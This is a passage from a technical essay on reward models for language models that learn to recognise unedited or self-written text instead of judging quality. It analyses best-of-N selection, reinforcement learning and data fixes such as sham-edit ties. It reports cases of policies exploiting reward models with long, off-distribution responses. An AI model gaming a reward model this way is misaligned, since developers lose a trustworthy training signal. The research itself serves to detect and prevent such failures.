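For example, the policy's original might beat an equally good original from the second model 70% of the time, which gives an authorship weight of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If the second model's original beats an outside editor's sham edit of it 60% of the time, the weight for being unedited is 0.41. If the edits replaced nearly all of the policy's wording, the two weights together would account for 1.25 of the origin weight of 1.27. Authorship would then explain about two thirds of the apparent preference for originals. As a check, the policy's rewrite of the second model's original should beat that original about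 61% of the time.

Part of the authorship weight may come from reward models' slight preference for responses from their own base model's family. *RewardBench 2* measured this preference by having reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The preference remained when the paper compared only reward models with the same training data.

Training data also mattered. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include responses that Tulu wrote, favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on other data did. The second-model pairs therefore need the same baseline as the sham test, a reward model built on the same base model but trained on ordinary data.

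### Expert edits and human captions

When experts edit the responses, the original is always the rejected one, which reverses the situation that the hypothesis describes. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) paired paragraphs written by language models with versions improved by professional writers, and used 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs to train reward models. A reward model could learn from these pairs to prefer good writing, edited writing or human writing.

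They tested their reward models on five sets of comparisons and included Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, as one of the baselines. One of the reward models below learned only which version was better, and the other also learned from quality scores that experts gave the paragraphs before and after editing:

| What the test compares | Trained on pairs only | Trained on pairs and scores | AI detector |
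|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors against models imitating them | 99.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Published stories and models' stories | 54.2% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Drafts by models and edited versions of them | 71.2% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors against writing students imitating them | 67.0% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Two models | 46.8% | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The reward models are almost perfect when a person wrote one text and a model wrote the other, but close to chance in the last row, where models wrote both texts. A preference for human writing would produce this pattern. However, the labels in the last row come from a public website and are probably noisy, and no system in the comparison reached 60% on them.

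The two rows above it suggest that the reward models also learned something about quality. Three professional writers ranked the drafts and edited versions, so the labels did not depend on who had edited what. The reward models agreed with these rankings much more often than the detector did. They also did better than the detector when people had written both texts, although in that test the researchers assumed the award-winning author's text was better.

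Chakrabarty and colleagues also undid the experts' edits and put them back one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase could reflect the reward model's sensitivity to small improvements in quality, but a preference for human authorship would explain it equally well, because each edit also makes the text a little more human.

Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing texts of the same origin. A language model wrote 20 edited versions of a draft, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit without using the scores. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The same model wrote both edits, so authorship alone can't easily explain why the writers preferred the one with the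 higher score. But the model had learned from experts' edits, and some versions may have resembled human writing more than others.

The expert edits are evidence of an authorship shortcut alongside some real judgment of quality. They don't support the original-response shortcut, because training penalised the original in every pair. If anything, they suggest that reversing the labels could replace a preference for the policy's writing with a preference for the editor's.

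Two reward models that Li and colleagues trained on image captions separate authorship from editing more directly. Both had 2 billion parameters in the frozen language model and learned from captions that the policy had written, but the policy's caption lost in one set of pairs and won in the other:

| Winner in training | Loser in training | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human caption | Policy's caption for the same image | 36.0% |
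| Policy's caption | Script's edit of that caption | 68.9% |

The first is the reward model that apparently learned to tell human writing from model writing, which would explain its below-chance score. It also did worse than random choice when selecting among 16 captions by a single policy. This happened in all four settings, although the difference was under one percentage point in one of them. Between 41% and 43% of the captions it chose mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 37% to 41% of randomly chosen captions. None of the captions were edited, so a preference for unedited text would not explain why it chose worse ones.

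These results support the idea that the reward model uses authorship as a shortcut, but not that it prefers unedited responses. Human and model captions also differ in length and style, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences the reward model used.

The second reward model's training matches the hypothesis more closely, since the policy's unedited caption was the preferred response in every pair. This model was as accurate as a reward model trained on human captions and edited copies of them. If it had learned only to recognise unedited text, it should have scored about 50% on responses that nobody had edited. But some of its accuracy may come from a length preference. Li and colleagues give that explanation for a similar reward model's 99.8% score on the benchmark's safety category. That model scored only about 60% on the five categories they consider more informative.

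The result therefore counts against a pure original-response shortcut, but the reward model could still have a smaller preference for originals. Li and colleagues did not test this model on edits that improved a caption, so we can't estimate an origin weight from their results.

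## What the shortcut does when the reward model ranks or trains the policy

A developer who uses best-of-N sampling might draw 16 responses from the policy and keep the one that scores highest. None of the responses has been edited, so a reward model that adds 5 points to unedited text adds 5 points to all 16 and leaves their order unchanged. If this bonus is all the reward model has learned, the responses tie and picking one is no better than choosing at random. Yet the same reward model would rank every held-out corruption pair correctly, because only one response in each pair gets the bonus.

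Suppose the policy gives the right cooking time for an egg 80% of the time. A good judge would find a right answer among 16 samples almost every time. A reward model that had learned only the shortcut would choose a right answer 80% of the time, however many samples it ranked.

An unedited response can look partly edited if it happens to contain a phrase the editor often uses, and the reward model will then score it lower. Suppose quality and the amount of such phrasing vary independently among the 16 candidates, and both are roughly normally distributed. If a difference of one standard deviation in quality changes the score by 0.5 points, and the same difference in phrasing changes it by 1 point, the correlation between score and quality is $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2} = 0.45$. The best of 16 candidates is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one, but the highest-scoring candidate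 is only $0.45 \times 1.77 = 0.79$ standard deviations better.

The harm in best-of-N therefore depends on how much the bonus varies among originals. Even a large bonus does no harm if every original gets the same amount. The developer can estimate this variation by running the trace detector on fresh samples from the policy and comparing the scores within each prompt.

### Choosing among the policy's own captions

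The reward model that had apparently learned to recognise human writing did worse than chance when choosing from 16 captions. Li and colleagues gave several other reward models the same test in four settings, which combine two sets of 500 prompts with policies of 2 and 8 billion parameters. They again measured the share of chosen captions that mention an absent object, and compared the results with random choice and with greedy decoding, where the policy writes a single caption by always taking the most probable next token.

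The reward model closest to the hypothesis is the one that Li and colleagues trained to score the policy's captions above a script's corruptions of them. It did no better than greedy decoding or random choice in any of the four settings, despite its 68.9% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench. There was plenty of room to do better, as the last column here shows. The other columns give greedy decoding and two more reward models, one trained on human captions and their corruptions, and one trained on the policy's own errors:

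| Prompts and policy | Greedy decoding | Trained on corrupted human captions (8B) | Trained on the policy's own errors (2B) | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B policy | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| First set, 8B policy | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| Second set, 2B policy | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
| Second set, 8B policy | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

Random choice averaged about 39% over the four settings, and the reward model trained on corrupted human captions averaged about 40%.

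The shortcut would explain why selection was no better than chance. But the reward model trained on corrupted human captions selected just as badly, and it had shown no preference for originals over edits that kept the caption true, so something else must explain its failure. One reason may be that the script it trained on mostly changed details such as colours, while the test counted objects that weren't there. A planted error also lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation among a prompt's 16 captions, so ordinary differences between captions could easily outweigh it.

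Wrong labels can also stop a reward model from selecting better responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained with half of its labels swapped did no better than chance when choosing among up to 64 responses. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for the caption results, because changing a colour at random seldom improves a caption.

A reward model trained on corruptions can still be a useful selector. The 8B policy generated 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs. An answer picked at random was right 64.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. The 2B reward model trained on corrupted human captions chose a right answer 77.6% of the time. But the untrained likelihood judge did so 76.0% of the time, and the difference could be chance, so training on the corruptions may have added little.

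### Training on the policy's successes and failures

For the reward model in the fourth column of the table, Li and colleagues paired a correct response with a wrong one that the same policy had written for the same prompt. An automatic check labeled the responses. Of the 3,462 pairs, 1,038 contained captions and the rest contained answers to questions. Nobody had edited either response, so the original-response shortcut could not lower the loss.

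This reward model cut the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with greedy decoding (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the reduction from the best possible choice. The reduction was still 4.1 points on the second prompt set when the training data excluded that set's pairs.

The same measure labelled the caption pairs and scored the result. It covers a fixed list of objects, so the gain shows that the chosen captions mentioned fewer absent objects from that list. The captions could have become more accurate in general, or they could have mentioned fewer things. Li and colleagues say that only a separate measure could settle this.

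On VL-RewardBench, another collection of preference pairs, the same reward model scored 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the 2B and 8B reward models trained on corruptions. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest score would have rejected the only one that improved the captions. This trade-off may not be inevitable, since a 4B model trained on corruptions rose from 68.0% to 69.0% after further training on the policy's errors.

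The comparison doesn't isolate the shortcut, because the two kinds of training data differ in more than editing. The policy's own errors are also the errors that best-of-N has to find. A cleaner experiment would use a script to insert objects that aren't in the image into the policy's captions, then test whether training on those captions improved selection as much.

### Reinforcement learning on corruption pairs

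In best-of-N, the policy stays as it is. In reinforcement learning it changes to earn a higher reward, and developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives $\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + r(y)/b$ plus a constant. Hence

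$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

A bonus that all of the policy's responses share multiplies every term by the same factor and changes nothing, just as in best-of-N.

Now suppose the reward model has learned the density ratio, the best score when winners and losers are independent. For corruption pairs, the reward is $\log(\pi_0/c)$, where $c(y)$ is the probability that the corruptor produces $y$. Substituting it gives

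$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{c(y)}\right)^{1/b}$$

With three possible responses and $b=1$, each response's weight is $\pi_0^2/c$. The weights are $0.36/0.2 = 1.8$, $0.09/0.3 = 0.3$ and $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and dividing by their sum of 2.12 gives the new probabilities:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Corruptor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
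| Reward | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| After training, $b=1$ | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| After training, $b=5$ | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Training concentrates the policy on responses that it already wrote most often and that the corruptor seldom wrote. This removes an error if C is a wrong cooking time, but it removes a good answer if C is correct and in the stiff wording that the corruptor tends to use. B loses half its share even if it is the best of the three, because the corruptor writes it as often as the policy does.

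Sharpening can improve accuracy. If the corruptor wrote every response equally often, the reward would be the log-likelihood under the starting policy, plus a constant. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the solution for this reward is the starting policy raised to the power $1+1/b$. In the paper, sampling from such a distribution with a power of 4 raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a set of competition problems from 50.8% to 71.4%, with no information about which answers were right. With a randomly initialised model, the samples became more likely but accuracy stayed at zero.

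Tomihari and Sato also prove when this works. As the power increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-likelihood among the responses the sharpened policy generates. The same derivation holds when any reward replaces log-likelihood and $1/b$ replaces the power. A reward model with the shortcut can therefore improve a policy whose typical answers are its best ones, but will make the policy worse where the typical answer is a common mistake.

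If the bonus is graded, the policy can exploit it by writing text that looks less and less like a corruption, but it can't gain more from a bonus that it already gets in full. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders' errors during reinforcement learning, similarly reports that errors the policy can find and reproduce cause training to stall or collapse, while random errors mostly slow it down.

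### Reinforcement learning on enhancement pairs

For enhancement pairs, the edited response wins and the reward is $\log(e/\pi_0)$, where $e(y)$ is the probability that the enhancer produces $y$. The solution becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1-1/b}\;e(y)^{\,1/b}$$

At $b=1$, the trained policy no longer depends on the starting policy and matches the enhancer exactly. If the enhancer writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a penalty of $b=2$ moves the policy only part of the way there, to about (0.45, 0.45, 0.11), while $b=0.5$ moves it past the enhancer to (0.10, 0.83, 0.07).

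*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train a small student model on a teacher's probabilities, and *D^2-OPD* (2026) restates it. In experiments on mathematics and code, Yang and colleagues found that students trained to go beyond the teacher's probabilities consistently did better than students trained only to match them, and sometimes outperformed the teacher.

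A reward model that only recognises the enhancer's text could therefore still improve the policy if the enhancer writes better responses. The policy would also pick up the enhancer's habits, useful or not. This failure is milder than the one with corruption pairs, which give the policy nothing better to move towards.

The difference matters when a developer mixes the two. With a share $s$ of corruption pairs, winners come from the policy and the enhancer, losers come from the corruptor and the policy, and the density ratio is

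$$\frac{s\,\pi_0(y) + (1-s)\,e(y)}{s\,c(y) + (1-s)\,\pi_0(y)}$$

With the same three responses and $b=1$, an even split between corruption and enhancement pairs raises the probability of B, the response the enhancer favours most, from 0.30 to 0.39. With 80% corruption pairs, B's probability falls to 0.23 even though its reward is slightly positive, because A's reward is larger.

All of this assumes the reward model gives the right density ratio for every response the policy might write. But it learns the ratio from examples and can be badly wrong on responses unlike them. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's responses above a smaller student's. When they froze the reward model and trained the student on its scores, the student began to exploit it after about 300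 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's.

Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the reward model kept learning from the student's latest responses. An automatic judge scored a 14-billion-parameter student 50.0 before training and 52.1 after, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. The reward model learned only from who wrote each response, without quality labels. The pairs contained no edits, so this result supports the enhancement calculation only by analogy.

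Even exact probabilities can be misleading as rewards. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that gave high rewards to a few very long, repetitive responses, which were rare at first until training made them common.

Li and colleagues offer the only direct evidence on training a policy with scores from a reward model that learned from edited pairs. They used DPO, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. The 8B reward model trained on corruptions scored the captions, and they used the highest-scoring ones as preferred responses and the lowest-scoring ones as rejected responses. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0%, but it also fell to 41.2% when the pairs were random. Training on the reward model's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances to mention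 an absent object. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model's choices had no demonstrated effect on the policy.

### What a developer would notice

A policy that performs poorly is, by itself, weak evidence of the shortcut, since *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy often correlates poorly with the policy's performance after training. Some more specific signs would be consistent with the shortcut, but each could have other causes.

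Training may barely change the policy. If the policy's responses all get about the same bonus, their scores differ little and the training signal is weak. If the policy does find a better kind of answer, that answer may look edited. Suppose the better answer gains 1 point for quality but loses 1.3 because it no longer looks like an original. With $b=0.5$, training multiplies its odds relative to the usual answer by $e^{-0.3/0.5} = 0.55$. Without the bonus, training would multiply them by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.4$.

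A strong penalty would also hold the policy back, and so would a reward model that ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be extremely slow when scores vary so little, even if the ranking is perfect. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The developer can tell these causes apart by scoring sham edits of the policy's responses. The edits would lower the scores sharply if the reward model had learned the shortcut, but would barely change them if it gave all responses similar scores.

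Another sign of the shortcut is that improved answers score below their original drafts. The shortcut would cause this whenever the bonus for unedited responses is larger than the gain in quality. A preference for short answers would too, because improvements often add text. If improvements that shorten the draft also score lower, length is a less likely cause.

The third sign is that the reward model does well on planted errors but poorly on natural ones, which the policy made by itself. A model that detects editing will show this pattern. A model that learned to judge quality from errors that were too easy will show it too. According to *BugPilot* (2025), coding agents told to plant bugs typically produce ones far simpler than real bugs.

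*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on planted bugs were right in fewer than 10% of their warnings about real code. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between planted and real bugs, but the rarity of real bugs could account for much of the gap. If 1% of code snippets contain a bug, a detector that catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of bug-free snippets will be right in only about 8% of its warnings. A fair comparison of planted and natural errors needs equal numbers of correct and faulty responses in both tests.

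### When planted errors cover the natural ones

If planted errors fail only because they are the wrong kind, an editor that reproduces the policy's real mistakes should solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small language models to catch errors in worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps and followed each with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to write the remark and the correction, but not the wrong step.

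For multiplication, Wu and colleagues designed the planted errors after studying the errors models made. They then collected 100 natural errors from each of the three models after training it only on correct solutions. For each natural error, they drew 10,000 planted ones for the same step. The planted errors included an exact copy of the natural one in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

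The models still learned mainly to catch planted errors. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, where Wu and colleagues did not report coverage, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted errors. The training improved final accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

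Wu and colleagues found an equally severe drop in Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. They added Sudoku to test whether the drop in multiplication occurred because checking a step is as hard as doing it. The researchers attribute the drop to the remaining mismatch between natural and planted errors. Natural errors depend on the context, and a list of planted errors can contain all of them without placing them where a model would make them.

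A mechanism close to the shortcut could also explain the result. A planted error is usually a step the model was unlikely to write, while a natural error is one that a nearly identical model did write. A model could therefore do well in training by catching steps that look unlike its own. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and their models continued a solution instead of scoring pairs of responses, so the study is evidence about reward models only by analogy. It does show that training on planted errors can fail to transfer to natural errors even when the planted errors cover the natural ones.

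Other training on planted errors has transferred better. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained on false statements that a language model had planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. Among 1,161 real reviews, the detector flagged all 20 that contained a false statement, but it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest, or about 250 reviews. Its performance on planted errors barely changed when different language models had planted them, so it can't have relied much on one model's editing patterns.

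## Building pairs whose labels cannot be guessed from the edit

When the data checks find traces that predict the label, the developer has to change the pairs. The easiest thing to change is how often the original wins.

### Balancing corruptions and enhancements within each prompt

For every original, the editor writes one worse version and one better version. The original is then preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, so the reward model can no longer lower its loss by recognising the original.

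An even split between corruption and enhancement pairs over the whole data set isn't enough, because the reward model can also use the prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The policy's answers to easy prompts leave little to improve, so 90% of the pairs on easy prompts are corruption pairs, while 90% of those on hard prompts are enhancement pairs. A reward model can then favour the original by $\log 9 = 2.20$ points on easy prompts and the edited version by the same amount on hard ones, and be right 90% of the time without judging the quality of any answer.

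Balancing requires a second edit of each original. Enhancements are harder to produce than corruptions because the editor has to know something that the policy left out. The two edits also provide a third pair without further editing, since the enhanced version should beat the corrupted one, and neither of those is an original. If the two kinds of edit leave different traces, that difference remains, and training on the third pair further reinforces the reward model's use of it.

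Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses edits that make answers worse and edits that make them better. For a question and two answers from UltraFeedback, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should decide quality, such as factuality or relevance, then rewrites an answer to change one of them and as little else as possible. It degrades answers that are strong on the attribute, so the original is labeled as better, and improves answers that are weak on it, so the rewrite is labeled as better. For the egg question, Gemini might give one answer the wrong cooking time and add the missing ice water to another.

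Crome then keeps only the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. This filter could upset the balance between types of edit by removing more pairs of whichever type is easier to rank.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can change other features too, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. They prove that irrelevant features do little harm even when there are very many of them, because the error grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the proof assumes that changing an attribute of quality never changes an irrelevant feature. Edit traces break that assumption, so the result doesn't rule out the original-response shortcut.

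Crome's original responses also come from a dataset of answers by many models, which may not include the policy. A reward model trained on Crome's pairs could learn to recognise Gemini's editing, but the pairs provide little evidence about a preference for one policy's own writing.

### Passing both responses through the same editor

The developer can also have the editor rewrite the winner, so that neither response is an original. In the egg example, the sham edit ("between 10 and 12 minutes") would replace the original as the winner over "2 to 3 minutes".

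In the earlier density-ratio example, plain wording was worth 2.60 points, because 10% of originals and 60% of corruptions had stiff wording. If 50% of the sham edits have stiff wording, plain wording is worth only $\log 1.25 + \log 1.2 = 0.41$ points.

This requires one more edit per pair. A slightly clumsy sham edit does little harm here, since a clumsy right answer is still better than a wrong one. But the method doesn't remove traces that appear only when the editor plants an error. It also can't correct any preference for unedited text that the reward model had before training, because no pair contains an original.

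Li and colleagues do something similar for image generators. They change one detail in a prompt, such as the colour of a motorcycle, and generate an image from each version of the prompt, using the same generator and random seed. They label the image from the unchanged prompt as preferred, and neither image is an edit of the other. Generating 1,212 pairs took five GPU-hours.

A reward model trained on such pairs agreed with the labels of a text-to-image benchmark 56.0% of the time, compared with 53.2% for always guessing the more common label. With 1,000 benchmark pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

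### Labelling sham edits as ties

A sham edit and its original should get the same score, and the developer can train the reward model on that directly. Crome uses this loss for a tie, where $\Delta$ is the score difference:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss for a tied pair is the average of the two Bradley-Terry losses computed with each response as the winner. A developer whose training program can't handle ties can get the same effect on average by choosing each tied pair's winner with a coin flip.

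The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, and its gradient is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(\Delta/2)$. When the scores differ by 2 points, a tied pair moves them together with a gradient of magnitude 0.38, while a corruption pair with the same gap moves them apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.12.

The blind reward model's only input is whether a response is an original. With $c$ corruption pairs and $t$ ties, its best bonus is $\log(1 + 2c/t)$, which is 2.20 points with one tie for every four corruption pairs and 1.10 points with equal numbers of each.

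Ties work better when the reward model can also detect quality, because it can then rank the corruption pairs correctly without a bonus for looking unedited. In the earlier example with one feature for quality and one for looking unedited, a sham edit lowered the reward by 2.25 points and a real drop in quality lowered it by 0.56. If sham ties replace half of the corruption pairs, the sham edit lowers the reward by 0.62 points and the drop in quality lowers it by 0.90.

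The main drawback is that sham edits have to be checked. If a sham edit made the answer worse, its label is wrong, and it trains the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used paraphrases in much the same way. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict human ratings of single responses. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response and added a penalty equal to ten times the squared difference between the model's scores for the original and the paraphrase. For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases as extra data, giving each paraphrase the same rating as its original.

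They tested all three models on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and irrelevant text. Each cell gives accuracy on the unaltered pairs, then on the altered ones:

| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 93.0%, 80.8% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 54.1% | 67.5%, 54.6% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
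| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 79.8%, 72.6% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 85.2%, 67.0% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs by 3 to 4 points in every category except Safety, where it fell. It also lowered accuracy on the unaltered pairs by 2 to 6 points. Some of that drop may come from faulty paraphrases, since nobody checked the meaning of more than a small sample. A squared penalty is also more sensitive to such mistakes than the tie loss, because its gradient keeps growing with the reward gap, while the gradient of the tie loss never exceeds one half.

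The alterations apply to both responses in a pair, so these figures don't show whether an original still scores higher than its own paraphrase. They do suggest that training on one kind of harmless edit carries over to others. That would help a developer whose sham edits can't cover every trace.

### What kind of tie works best

Srivastava and colleagues make Crome's standard ties without further editing, by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. If the question is about the height of Mount Everest, the two egg answers, "10 to 12 minutes" and "2 to 3 minutes", are equally useless, so they tie. Any remaining score gap must come from something other than how well they answer the question. The ties include both UltraFeedback pairs and Crome's own edited pairs, so they cover features that changed along with an edit.

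Srivastava and colleagues compared these ties with two other kinds. One paired an answer with its paraphrase, which is effectively a sham edit. The other rewrote the worse answer until its content matched the better one. Training with any of the three kinds beat training without ties. Ties that used unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and ties with matched content did best on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that paraphrases did less well because rewriting can accidentally change the content, and because paraphrases vary in fewer ways than real responses do.

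They compared the full method with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, which reuses responses across prompts. These are the RewardBench averages for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise: reads both answers and picks one | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Bradley-Terry: scores each answer separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

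Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench is 5.3 points in the pairwise setting but only 2.0 for the kind of reward model that best-of-N and reinforcement learning normally use. Most of its gains were in safety and reasoning. RewardBench doesn't compare originals with equally good rewrites, so the results can't show whether Crome removed a preference for either.

Using an unrelated question also leaves one shortcut available. The reward model could learn to favour unedited text only when the response fits the prompt, which would satisfy every tie and still rank every corruption pair correctly. A simple reward model that adds a fixed bonus for text that looks unedited can't learn this rule, but a large one might. Sham edits on the real question rule out this shortcut, so they are worth the extra work for at least part of the data.

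The developer can use fewer ties by choosing them well. If the reward model already scores both responses in a tie equally, the gradient is zero and training on that tie doesn't change the model. *Selective Tie Learning* describes a rule based on this: the developer trains the reward model once without ties, uses it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keeps those with the largest score gaps.

The experiments used DPO to train a small Llama model to choose between hotels. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. With 500 ties chosen by the rule, the model reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% when the ties were chosen at random. In a task where emojis were the irrelevant feature, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

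A program made those ties by swapping fields or deleting emojis, so quality couldn't change. Sham edits by a language model are riskier, because a large gap may mean the edit damaged the answer. If 3% of a pool of 10,000 sham edits are faulty and nearly all have large gaps, more than half of the 500 selected ties could be wrong. People should therefore check the edits after the selection, when there are fewer to read.

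### Making the edits small

Ties limit how much a reward model can rely on traces of editing. Smaller edits leave less of a trace, so Li and colleagues prefer to make edits with scripts rather than language models.

Word swaps alone may even work better than a mixture of edits. In their tests, reward models trained only on swaps scored 70.7% to 71.3% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the usual mixture, which also spliced and reordered captions. Scores on Multimodal RewardBench were almost the same. The mixture also included captions from other images, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone.

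A script costs almost nothing to run, but it can introduce only the errors that someone programmed. The choice of errors affects the reward model more than a benchmark average shows. Li and colleagues ranked their edits by how much each lowered CLIP's score for the match between image and caption, then trained one reward model on the top quarter and another on the bottom quarter. The two models scored within a point of each other on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but on VL-RewardBench one was better at spotting invented details (78.4% against 72.0%) and the other at judging reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

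If a script changes only cooking times, the reward model might likewise learn about times and nothing about food safety. A small edit may also be recognizable because it introduces a wrong number that the policy would never write. The script can reduce this risk by copying its wrong times from the policy's own mistakes.

### Adding pairs that nobody edited

A natural pair consists of two fresh responses and a label from a person or a trusted judge. Like edited pairs whose edits leave no trace, natural pairs can teach the reward model about quality but can't undo a bonus learned from corruptions. They are still worth including because they contain the kind of response the reward model will score in use.

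Natural pairs may need more training as well as labels. Li and colleagues trained their usual small reward model on 15,000 natural pairs from RLAIF-V, and it reached 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench. The same number of edited pairs gave 67% to 68%. The natural pairs reached 68.6% only when the underlying language model was trained as well. The edited captions were more than twice as long, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

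RRM builds extra training pairs from natural pairs without collecting new labels. For each prompt, it takes the two responses to that prompt and four responses to two other prompts. It labels any on-topic response as better than any off-topic one, and two off-topic responses as a tie. This gives 14 extra pairs per prompt. The same response now wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so a feature such as length predicts the label much less well.

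Most of the extra pairs are easy, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues kept only those on which an ordinary model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Leaving out the ties barely changed the policies they then trained, whereas Crome clearly gained from its ties.

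In one experiment, they deliberately added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the winning responses and trained both kinds of model on the result. Then they drew 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9B, added the same prefix to 5% to 50% of them, and had each model choose the best. The ordinary model chose answers with the prefix more often than RRM did. An ordinary reward model can therefore learn to favor a meaningless prefix even when only a tenth of the winning responses carry it. This is evidence by analogy for edit traces, because the prefix marked winning responses rather than losing ones.

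Applying RRM's swapping to corruption pairs would give each prompt its own original and corruption, plus two originals and two corruptions from other prompts. Of the 15 possible pairs, nine set an original against a corruption. The original wins three of these, the corruption wins two because it is on topic, and four are ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, the original has five wins to the corruption's four, so the best bonus for the blind reward model is $\log(5/4) = 0.22$ points. If the model can also recognise the topic, the two pairs that the corruption wins no longer lower the bonus, which rises to $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. Both figures assume that the bonus is the same on and off topic. If the bonus can differ, RRM has the same gap as Crome's unrelated questions.

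### Using the policy's own verified errors

If an automatic check can tell right answers from wrong ones, the developer can pair the policy's own successes and failures instead of planting errors, so the pairs contain no traces of editing. This method improved Li and colleagues' choice of captions and also helped with images. A reward model trained on 3,000 such pairs from an image generator picked images that passed the check 5.4 percentage points more often than random choice (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3).

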